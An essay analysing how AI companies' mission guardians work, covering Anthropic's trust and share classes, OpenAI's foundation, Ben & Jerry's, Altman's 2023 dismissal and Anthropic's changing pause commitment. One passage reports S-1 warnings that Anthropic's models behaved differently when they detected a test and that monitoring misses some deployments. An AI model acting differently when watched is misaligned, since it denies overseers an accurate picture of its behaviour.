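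Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four in office in October 2026, when the fifth seat was empty: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who can't judge a technical safety claim may have to rely on the executives they are supposed to check.

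The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it could do so only indirectly. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document it filed with regulators before selling shares to the public, that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule the executives. In Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, reports seeing nothing that explicitly requires such a decision to go to the board.

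The trust's control of the board is also less certain than it sounds. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, Anthropic promises that directors elected through Class T will be a majority. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three of the seven directors, and the other stockholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. If the trust wanted to replace most of the board over a dangerous release, it could be sure of replacing only three directors.

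A majority is also useful only if the trust fills its seats. Before the listing, it could elect four of the seven directors outright. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that one of the four resigned in May 2026 and that the trust hadn't named a replacement by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, so his side would have won any vote that split the two groups. There is no sign that such a vote came up, but the trust left the seat empty for at least four months when it could have filled it.

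Trustees can act only on what they know. Anthropic's pre-listing charter required the company to notify them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. But executives may not know about some problems either. Gadinis points to warnings in the S-1 that Anthropic's models have behaved differently when they detect a test, that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as its AI, Claude, writes most of the code.

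### Founders, employees and the investors' kill switch

Another special share, the only one in Class F, protects the founders from being outvoted by investors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds it. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose, and it earns nothing. The public buys Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9% of the votes. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them.

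Unlike the trustees, the founders have a great deal of money at stake. Each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the November 20 price, and together they own about 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still more than half of the general votes. If a delayed release cut the share price by a tenth, each founder would lose about $2.1 billion on paper, or $430 million counting only the shares they plan to keep. That gives them a strong incentive to avoid delays, though people that rich may care less about such a loss than an employee who was counting on their shares to buy a house.

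The founders' control also depends on their agreeing with one another. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. A serious disagreement over safety could therefore let investors decide anything that went to a stockholder vote. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share never expires, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after the founders' share is gone.

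Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is one reader's summary of a long legal document, and the exact terms matter, because an override that needs nearly all employees would protect the trust much better than one that needs half. But if Mowshowitz is right, the trust's security depends on the staff's convictions, which rapid hiring can dilute.

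Investors used to have a similar power. Under the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change or end the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to rise over time. Fried and Reiter, in a 2026 paper on mission guardians, call this power a kill switch. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic hadn't published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. By October 2026, loops could find no override in the charter and inferred that it must be in the still-secret trust agreement.

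It is unclear whether the investors' kill switch survived the listing. If the required majority is a share of all general votes, investors can no longer reach it alone, because the public's shares carry at most 49.9% of those votes. Reaching 75%, for example, would take the founders plus the holders of half the public votes. A rule that counts investors' votes separately could have preserved the kill switch. But if the override by founders and employees replaced it, those insiders now hold the power that investors used to have.

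### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

The body that guards OpenAI's mission has broader powers than its counterpart at Anthropic, but also more to lose by using them. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the company and so has a financial stake in its success. Stokel-Walker describes a memorandum with California's attorney general that confirms the foundation's power to appoint and remove every director of the company. The memorandum also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

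OpenAI's committee has more direct power over releases than anyone at Anthropic outside its management, but it has to step in to use that power. Normally, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If they approve it and the committee does nothing, the release goes ahead. OpenAI could instead require the committee to approve each major release, so that a distracted or timid committee would delay models rather than let them through.

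Caution would also cost the foundation money. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, so a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost it about $13 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases or other good causes. The directors wouldn't lose that money personally, but they might see a halt as a choice between two good causes and hesitate longer than they would over a choice between safety and profit.

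Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the settlement gives more protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

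The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because they oversee charities in their states. Delaware's conditions require the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, which is much stricter than the ordinary duty of directors at a public benefit corporation. Neither attorney general profits when OpenAI releases a model, but both are elected officials with many other duties, and they may not want to drive a large employer out of the state.

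They can also agree to change the conditions. If OpenAI's structure lowers the price investors will pay for its shares, an expert quoted in Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask them to modify the 2025 agreement. Billions of dollars would depend on their answer.

| Device | Who holds the power | What they can do | How it could change or end | What they could lose by using it |
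|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBC duty | Directors of either company | Put the purpose ahead of profit | Vote of the board and stockholders | Value of any shares they own |
| LTBT | Anthropic's trustees | Elect and remove three directors, nominate a seventh | Override by founders and employees, on Mowshowitz's reading | Goodwill, but no money |
| Class F share | Anthropic's founders | Decide most stockholder votes | Lapses when fewer than three founders remain | Billions of dollars each |
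| Non-profit control | OpenAI Foundation | Replace any director, halt a release | New agreement with the attorneys general | Part of the value of its 26% stake |
| State conditions | Two attorneys general | Hold OpenAI to the agreement | Their own consent to new terms | Political support, but no money |

### Companies without a guardian

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no comparable body to enforce a mission. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Musk controls. DeepMind sought more independence, but in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a separate legal structure.

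Founders like these can keep an expensive safety commitment even if every other shareholder objects. But nobody inside the company can hold them to a commitment they no longer want to keep. Anthropic's founders have nearly the same control over stockholder votes, so Anthropic differs in having three or four directors they can't choose on their own.

AI companies may behave differently because of how they make money rather than how they are governed. Gadinis points out that Anthropic sells mainly to banks, insurers, drugmakers and other businesses that value predictability, while xAI relies heavily on advertising revenue, which a less restrained chatbot may increase by being more engaging. A company whose customers pay for caution may look well governed when it is mostly following its commercial interests. The mission's guardian is tested only when those customers want something unsafe, or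 want a product sooner than the company can make it safe.

### Power that moves to employees and partners

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described an "amoral drift" in which public companies can end up choosing profit even if most of their shareholders would rather they didn't. Suppose a buyer offers a high price for a company, planning to scrap its expensive safety tests. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision to sell hardly affects the outcome, which creates another free-rider problem. They all sell, and the tests end even though most shareholders wanted to keep them.

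Special voting rights prevent such a takeover at Anthropic and OpenAI, because nobody can buy control on the stock market. But critics of this approach argue that the drift still happens, because limiting shareholders' power gives more influence to anyone else the company can't do without, particularly skilled employees and the partners who supply its computing power. Many of them also have large stakes in its profits. Even without a vote, employees can threaten to join a rival, as most of OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and a supplier can withhold chips or credit.

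If Anthropic's directors wanted to withdraw a major product, they would have to consider how the company would then pay its suppliers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an amended S-1 listed $895.4 billion in commitments to pay for computing power. That equals about 13 years of revenue if every quarter matched the third quarter's $17 billion. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance some of the payments, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Google bought about $10 billion worth and could provide another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions.

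Still, Anthropic depends on its partners less than these figures suggest, at least in the short run. It expected to net about $117 billion from selling shares in November. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.6 billion, so that money would cover more than six such quarters with no revenue. If Anthropic delayed one new model, it would also still earn revenue from existing ones. Costs will grow as more of the commitments fall due, but for now Anthropic could afford to delay a release for a few months if its leaders wanted to.

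Employees can also support the guardian if enough of them would resign over a reckless release. Guardians seem to need allies among the staff, as well as supply contracts that let the company delay a model without defaulting. Giving power back to shareholders wouldn't solve the problem, because it would add their demand for profit to that of employees and partners.

### Guardians who answer to nobody

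Fried and Reiter have nearly the opposite worry. They argue that guardians who choose their own successors endanger both investors and the mission. They name this danger after Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker whose independent board fought its owner. Such guardians could waste investors' money on causes that have little to do with the mission, or be wrong about what the mission requires, and nobody could replace them. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and the founders helped to choose the first trustees. Frazier called relying on five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

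According to Fortune's account of the paper, published before the S-1, Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could end the trust. If investors have since lost that power, the change may be good for the mission. A supermajority requirement protects the trust when investors disagree with one another, but they are least likely to disagree when the trust blocks a very profitable release. Even an 85% threshold would give little protection if the holders of 95% of the shares wanted the money.

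An override by founders and employees avoids some of this, because they may care about the mission as well as their shares. But they also work for the managers whose decision the trust would oppose. A safer arrangement might let an outside body with no stake, such as a court or a public regulator, remove trustees for neglecting their duties, but not for costing investors money.

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued that directors with discretion to help other groups will rarely do so at shareholders' expense, because shareholders elect them and much of their pay depends on the share price. Anthropic's trust elects some of the company's directors, so those directors don't need shareholders' votes, but they still have a financial reason to favor shareholders if they receive shares. In *Anthropic's Safety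 Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier (2026) discussed the S-1 with Tallarita and asked what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. By the 2020 paper's reasoning, the company should pay the trust's directors a fixed cash salary.

### Companies owned by foundations

Guardians who answer to no owners are fairly new in AI, but Danish foundations have controlled large companies for generations. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. A public authority supervises the foundations and must approve changes to their charters, which partly answers Fried and Reiter's objection that nobody watches the guardians.

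The Carlsberg Foundation has used brewing profits to support science since the nineteenth century, so a foundation can preserve a purpose for a long time. But it loosened a rule that protected its control when the rule became expensive to keep. Its charter once required it to own more than half of the brewery's shares. In 2007, when Carlsberg needed money to buy a rival, the foundation lowered the minimum to a quarter and kept a majority of the votes.

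This evidence is limited, partly because founders usually give foundations companies that are already successful, so some might have lasted anyway. A foundation's purpose is also easier to keep than an AI company's mission. A foundation that funds science with beer profits wants the brewery to sell more beer, whereas the guardian of an AI company's mission may have to stop the company from selling something people want to buy.

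Foundations can also be forceful owners. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about three-quarters of the votes in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk with about 28% of its shares, a stake close in size to the OpenAI Foundation's. In 2025, as the company lost ground to a rival in weight-loss drugs, the foundation and the company disagreed over how quickly to bring in new directors, and the chair and six other directors left. The foundation used its power to make the company compete harder, whereas an AI company's guardian might have to make the company compete less aggressively.

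## What happened when mission guardians were tested

Few guardians have used their power against their company's investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, know of only three companies whose guardians could overrule investors to protect a mission that sharply conflicted with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI tried to overrule investors and lost. Google DeepMind's founders sought similar protection for years but never got it.

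### Ben & Jerry's and the Israeli licence

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the ice cream maker's social mission. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. The board could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways the directors reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finances, operations and everything else the agreement didn't assign to the board.

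For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The board says it saved a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008 by objecting that closing it would conflict with the social mission. If so, guardians with limited powers changed an expensive decision. Successes like this get little publicity, so judging guardians by their public crises probably makes them look less effective than they are.

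In 2021 the board decided that Ben & Jerry's should stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. That July the company announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The chief executive added, against the board's wishes, that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. Israeli law doesn't let a seller refuse customers because of where they are, so leaving the settlements probably meant leaving Israel too.

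At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of its stock, less than a thousandth of the company's value. But the activist investor Nelson Peltz also bought shares, urged the chief executive to end the boycott and later joined Unilever's board. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement. However, Unilever had also just published disappointing results, and the news story they cite for the fall has a headline attributing it to rising commodity prices. It is therefore unclear how much of the loss the boycott caused.

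Unilever owned the assets, so it didn't need to win the argument. In June 2022 it settled a lawsuit from Zinger by giving him the Israeli business permanently, along with the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians harmed investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. The guardians had tried to let Zinger's licence lapse, but the settlement made him an owner who could sell the ice cream in the settlements indefinitely.

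The board, however, sued Unilever for breaking the acquisition agreement, so in the board's view Unilever had defeated the mission by ignoring the guardians' rights. The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, defended the decision to end the sales and denied that it was a boycott of Israel. After the transfer, Ben & Jerry's said it would no longer profit from its ice cream in Israel, so the directors got some of what they wanted if their main aim was for the company to stop taking part. The settlement of their lawsuit also committed Unilever to give $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups and, after an amendment, to spend $2 million a year on Palestinian almonds or their growers for at least ten years. The board later accused Unilever of breaking those promises, which Unilever denied.

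Fried and Reiter also doubt that the decision fell within the mission at all, since the founding documents called the mission nonpartisan and focused on matters such as sustainable farming. But the agreement allowed the mission to evolve if it stayed consistent with its history, and the two sides could reasonably disagree about whether this decision did. Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

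In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a new company. The new owner imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the owner had appointed. The former directors are challenging these changes in court.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

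DeepMind's founders asked for protections when Google bought the London AI lab in 2014. Google agreed to set up an ethics board and promised that nobody would use their technology for military purposes. Google never published the board's members or powers, so outsiders can't tell whether the board could have stopped anything. Walter Isaacson writes in his biography of Elon Musk, a board member, that it met only once.

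The founders then spent years negotiating for legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, after the talks had ended, that they had considered a structure used by non-profit groups because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google could refuse without making any threat, because it owned the lab and paid for its researchers and computers. In 2019 DeepMind lost about £477 million, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the models and computers. They had much more bargaining power before the sale, when they could still have turned Google down or made it write the board's powers into the contract.

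DeepMind has continued its safety research, but the promise about military use has not lasted. In 2024 Time reported that nearly 200 DeepMind staff had signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with militaries. Their main concern was a contract with Israel's government, which Google said was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons from its published principles, arguing that companies and democratic governments should work together on national security.

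This is only a weak test of the governance explanation, because DeepMind never had a guardian with known powers. But it fits the prediction that a promise is likely to fade when nobody outside management can enforce it.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI's guardians had far more formal power. Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Its certificate of incorporation, quoted in *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026), "irrevocably dedicated" the organization's property to its purpose and barred any private person from benefiting from its income.

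Donations soon fell far short of what the research would cost. In 2019 OpenAI's board created a for-profit arm, moved the staff into it and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. The new arm capped investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's directors had full control of the for-profit arm and apparently no duty to make money for its investors.

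On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward, and some worried that Altman was selling products too quickly to be safe. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that they wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

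Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit arm and had committed up to $13 billion, yet it learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes beforehand. No investor could outvote the board. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research team and assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them. On November 20, about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had named interim CEO. Two days later the board agreed to bring Altman back, and every director except Adam D'Angelo agreed to leave.

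The staff had a strong financial reason to sign the letter. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes investors pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares during the crisis and considering whether the shares were now worth nothing. After Altman's return, a share sale went ahead that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. But employees might also have signed because they trusted Altman, because they found the board's brief explanation inadequate, or because they didn't want to be left behind if their colleagues quit. The letter doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most.

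Fried and Reiter count this as another case of guardians endangering investors and defeating their own purpose. Altman stayed, nearly all the guardians left, and the researchers who were reportedly most concerned about safety, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to start rival companies. This account is fair, but it doesn't show that doing nothing would have been safer. Some of those researchers might have left anyway, and a board can't protect a mission if it can't rely on what its chief executive tells it. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, notes that neither Murati nor Sutskever, who had been a guardian himself, gave their new company a guardian.

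### Why authority on paper wasn't enough

During the crisis, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it couldn't be their duty to let the company die. One of them answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That argument would make sense if the researchers had scattered and dangerous work had slowed. But given Microsoft's offer to hire them, most would probably have carried on together at a company where the nonprofit had no say.

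Suppose the directors valued OpenAI under a more careful chief executive at 10 points, OpenAI under Altman at 0, and the same staff working at Microsoft at −5. If they thought there was a 20% chance that the staff would leave, dismissing Altman was worth 7 points on average (80% of 10, minus 20% of 5). Once 700 people signed the letter, they might have put the chance at about 90%. Standing firm was then worth −3.5 points, so taking Altman back, at 0 points, was better. In this example, the directors should give in whenever the chance of mass departure is above two-thirds.

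Paying directors nothing and giving them no shares protects them from bribery, but not from threats to the mission. The more a guardian thinks the mission depends on having a leading AI company, the more effective it is to threaten to take that company apart.

The governance explanation therefore needs a further condition, which is that the people a guardian has authority over can't easily take what the company needs somewhere else. At OpenAI, the staff could leave with their skills, and Microsoft supplied the computing power. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Unilever could get around Ben & Jerry's directors by moving the Israeli business out of their reach, without anyone resigning.

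OpenAI's directors may also have failed because they prepared poorly. *Amoral Drift* suggests that they were too far from daily work to anticipate how employees and Microsoft would react. They could have explained themselves more fully, won over senior staff beforehand, or started with something smaller, such as an order to delay one product. That would have given engineers much less reason to quit than the sudden removal of a popular chief executive. We can't tell from one crisis whether a better-prepared board would have won.

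The same threat could defeat Anthropic's trust. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement hadn't yet been tested, and that others might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

### What the attorneys general could enforce

OpenAI's nonprofit structure was more useful two years later. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits. The nonprofit would have kept a significant stake but given up control. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap.

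After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, whose approval it needed, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The final agreement followed in October. Latsonas reports that the attorneys general had raised the possibility of blocking the planned change. Former employees had also filed a brief urging a federal court to take the limits of the original nonprofit form seriously. OpenAI told its staff that it had changed course after hearing from "civic leaders" and the attorneys general, so critics may have had some influence too.

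The attorneys general succeeded where the board had failed because OpenAI needed their consent and couldn't get it from anyone else. Employees could move to Microsoft, but a charity can't escape its existing obligations by threatening to leave for a more lenient state. An ordinary company with the same mission statement would have needed approval only from its own board and stockholders.

The attorneys general did not preserve the nonprofit's right, under the old structure, to all profit above the cap. The nonprofit now owns 26% of the company, so it gets about 26 cents of each dollar above the old cap, or somewhat more if OpenAI's value rises enough for it to receive extra shares. With a cap of 100 times its investment, Microsoft could have received $1.3 trillion before reaching it, so the loss matters only if OpenAI becomes one of the most valuable companies in history. But the cap was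 meant for that outcome, and by May 2026 investors already valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

The agreement also leaves the guardians exposed to the kind of pressure that defeated them in 2023. The attorneys general can insist that the nonprofit keep its powers, but they can't stop staff with valuable shares from leaving after it uses them, and the company still needs outside computing power. Someone worried about the mission might therefore fear that the directors will do too little. Fried and Reiter, who consider the new structure very similar to the old one, worry instead that the directors could again do too much.

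### What the jury decided in Musk's lawsuit

Private critics have much less power to enforce a nonprofit's mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that in Delaware, normally only the directors and the attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties, so donors cannot. In 2024 Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million over several years, sued on different grounds in a federal court in California, claiming that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves.

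Musk wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman removed from their posts, and the for-profit company dismantled. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come without conditions and that he had himself supported creating a for-profit arm. They said he was trying to hurt a competitor of xAI, which he had founded the year before.

On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. They therefore did not decide whether a charitable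 trust existed or whether OpenAI had breached one. They also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its employees, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The judge also dismissed Musk's claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach.

The verdict is therefore a legal victory for OpenAI, but it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI kept its original promise. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal, and by late May they were also preparing for a possible second phase on his antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026).

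Musk lost because the jury evidently thought he had known about the conduct he complained of for more than three years before he sued, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains. Deadlines for suing make it hard to enforce a mission that changes gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, took far more of Microsoft's money in 2023 and removed the profit cap in 2025. A critic who sues after the first step may have little harm to show, but waiting until the change is unmistakable may mean suing too late. The attorneys general avoided this problem because OpenAI needed their approval to restructure.

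Even so, the lawsuit revealed information that OpenAI had no duty to publish. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified about why they had dismissed Altman, and Brockman disclosed that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion.

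## Competition and Anthropic's promise to pause

A court or a mission guardian can hold one company to its promise but can't make that company's rivals slow down. In February 2026, Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to stop training and releasing models whenever the required safeguards weren't ready. A company that sincerely wants to keep such a promise may still do better by breaking it, depending on what its rivals do and how much a company gains by going ahead alone.

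### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies have promised to hold back any model they can't make safe. If both keep the promise, each gets a payoff of 3, counting profit, reputation and the benefit of living in a safer world. If both drop it, each gets 1. If only one company keeps it, that company loses customers and gets 0, while its rival gets 2.

| One company's payoff | If the rival keeps the promise | If the rival drops it |
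|---|---|---|
| Keeps the promise | 3 | 0 |
| Drops the promise | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival keeps its promise. Keeping the promise is then worth 3p on average, and dropping it is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Keeping is better only if 3p is more than 1 + p, so p must be above 50%. At 60%, keeping is worth 1.8 and dropping 1.6, while at 40% they are worth 1.2 and 1.4. Both companies do best if both keep the promise, but a rumour that one of them is wavering could make both drop it.

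Suppose instead that a company releasing a model alone wins most of the market and gets 4 instead of 2. Dropping the promise is then worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is 1 more than keeping it, whatever the value of p. Trust no longer helps, because even a company certain that its rival will keep its promise gains by breaking its own. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call the version with a payoff of 2 a stag hunt.

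Nobody knows the real payoffs, and they probably change over time. A company that keeps building while others pause gains little if customers are slow to switch, but a lot if a few months' lead lets it use its best model to build a better one. The growing role of AI in AI research therefore probably makes the situation more like a prisoner's dilemma.

### What could change the payoffs

A company can commit to keeping its promise only as long as its rival does. If the rival cheats, the company goes ahead too, and the rival gets 1 instead of 4. The rival gets 3 by keeping its promise, so it does so even in the prisoner's dilemma. But this works only if the company finds out about cheating in time. If it notices with probability q, a rival that cheats gets 4 − 3q on average, which is more than 3 when q is less than a third. Rivals can see a release on the day it happens, while a training run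 may stay secret for months. A company might also wrongly conclude that a careful rival has cheated, and both promises would then collapse even though neither company had broken its promise first.

Outside enforcement requires less trust between companies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gains 1 point by dropping the promise, whatever its rival does, so any fine above 1 point makes keeping the promise the better choice. The regulator then has to monitor both companies, instead of the companies monitoring each other.

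*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and colleagues, 2022) models a race in which developers can work safely or take risks to go faster, and higher-earning strategies become more common. Punishing all risk-taking sometimes made society worse off, because it also held back innovation that was worth the risk. The researchers then let developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to work safely, with penalties only for signatories who broke it. This produced good results in all the short races they considered, whether other developers or an institution imposed the penalties. But the result depends on the agreement being binding, and an AI company can rewrite its own safety framework.

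Dario Amodei thinks competition can also push companies towards safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits had done so, other companies almost always became more interested in that practice. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma, safety-minded recruits and customers moved 1.5 points from a company that dropped the promise alone to the rival that kept it. The company that dropped it would then get 2.5 and the rival 1.5, so each company would do better by keeping the promise, whatever the other did.

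Some evidence supports this "race to the top". Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published its own in 2023. But publishing a framework is much easier than carrying out a pause, so this doesn't show that rivals would copy a pause. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, for which he considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate.

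### How the promise changed between 2023 and 2026

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated September 19, 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability before the safeguards for that level were ready. The policy drew on ideas from Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR.

This version had one narrow exception based on the conduct of others, which Williams and Freund quote in a footnote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence.

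The second version, dated October 15, 2024, sounded at least as firm as the first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens by calling itself a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But a footnote widened the exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it said it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

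If any one rival can trigger an escape clause, whether the promise holds depends on the least careful rival. Suppose Anthropic has five rivals, each with an independent 30% chance of passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The 2023 exception would have released Anthropic from its promise only if one of the five had been close to causing a global catastrophe.

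The next two updates were smaller. Version 2.1, in March 2025, clarified which thresholds would require safeguards stronger than ASL-3, Anthropic's name for a set that includes filters against misuse and protection against theft. Version 2.2, on May 14, narrowed the range of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard covered. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to Anthropic's log of updates, the "minor revision" also excluded other sophisticated insiders. The change may have been reasonable, since insiders are very hard to stop, but Anthropic made it eight days before first applying the ASL-3 safeguards to a model.

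Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the pause commitment. It lists the company's own plans in one column and recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals did, but it made security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves a recommendation that it would follow only under certain conditions.

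Two documents partly replaced the old promise. Every three to six months, Anthropic would publish a Risk Report on its models, including some it used only internally, and explain why it thought the benefits justified the risks. If that explanation relied heavily on risks that rivals were creating anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report. A Frontier Safety Roadmap would list safety goals, and Anthropic would publicly grade its own progress on them, but they were explicitly not hard commitments.

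In an appendix, Anthropic retained a conditional promise to delay, but only for models able to speed up research dramatically. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would delay its own until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained. If it had strong evidence that all competitors with such models could make that argument for theirs, it would delay until its own protections were at least as good. It didn't promise to delay in a close race if even one rival was careless.

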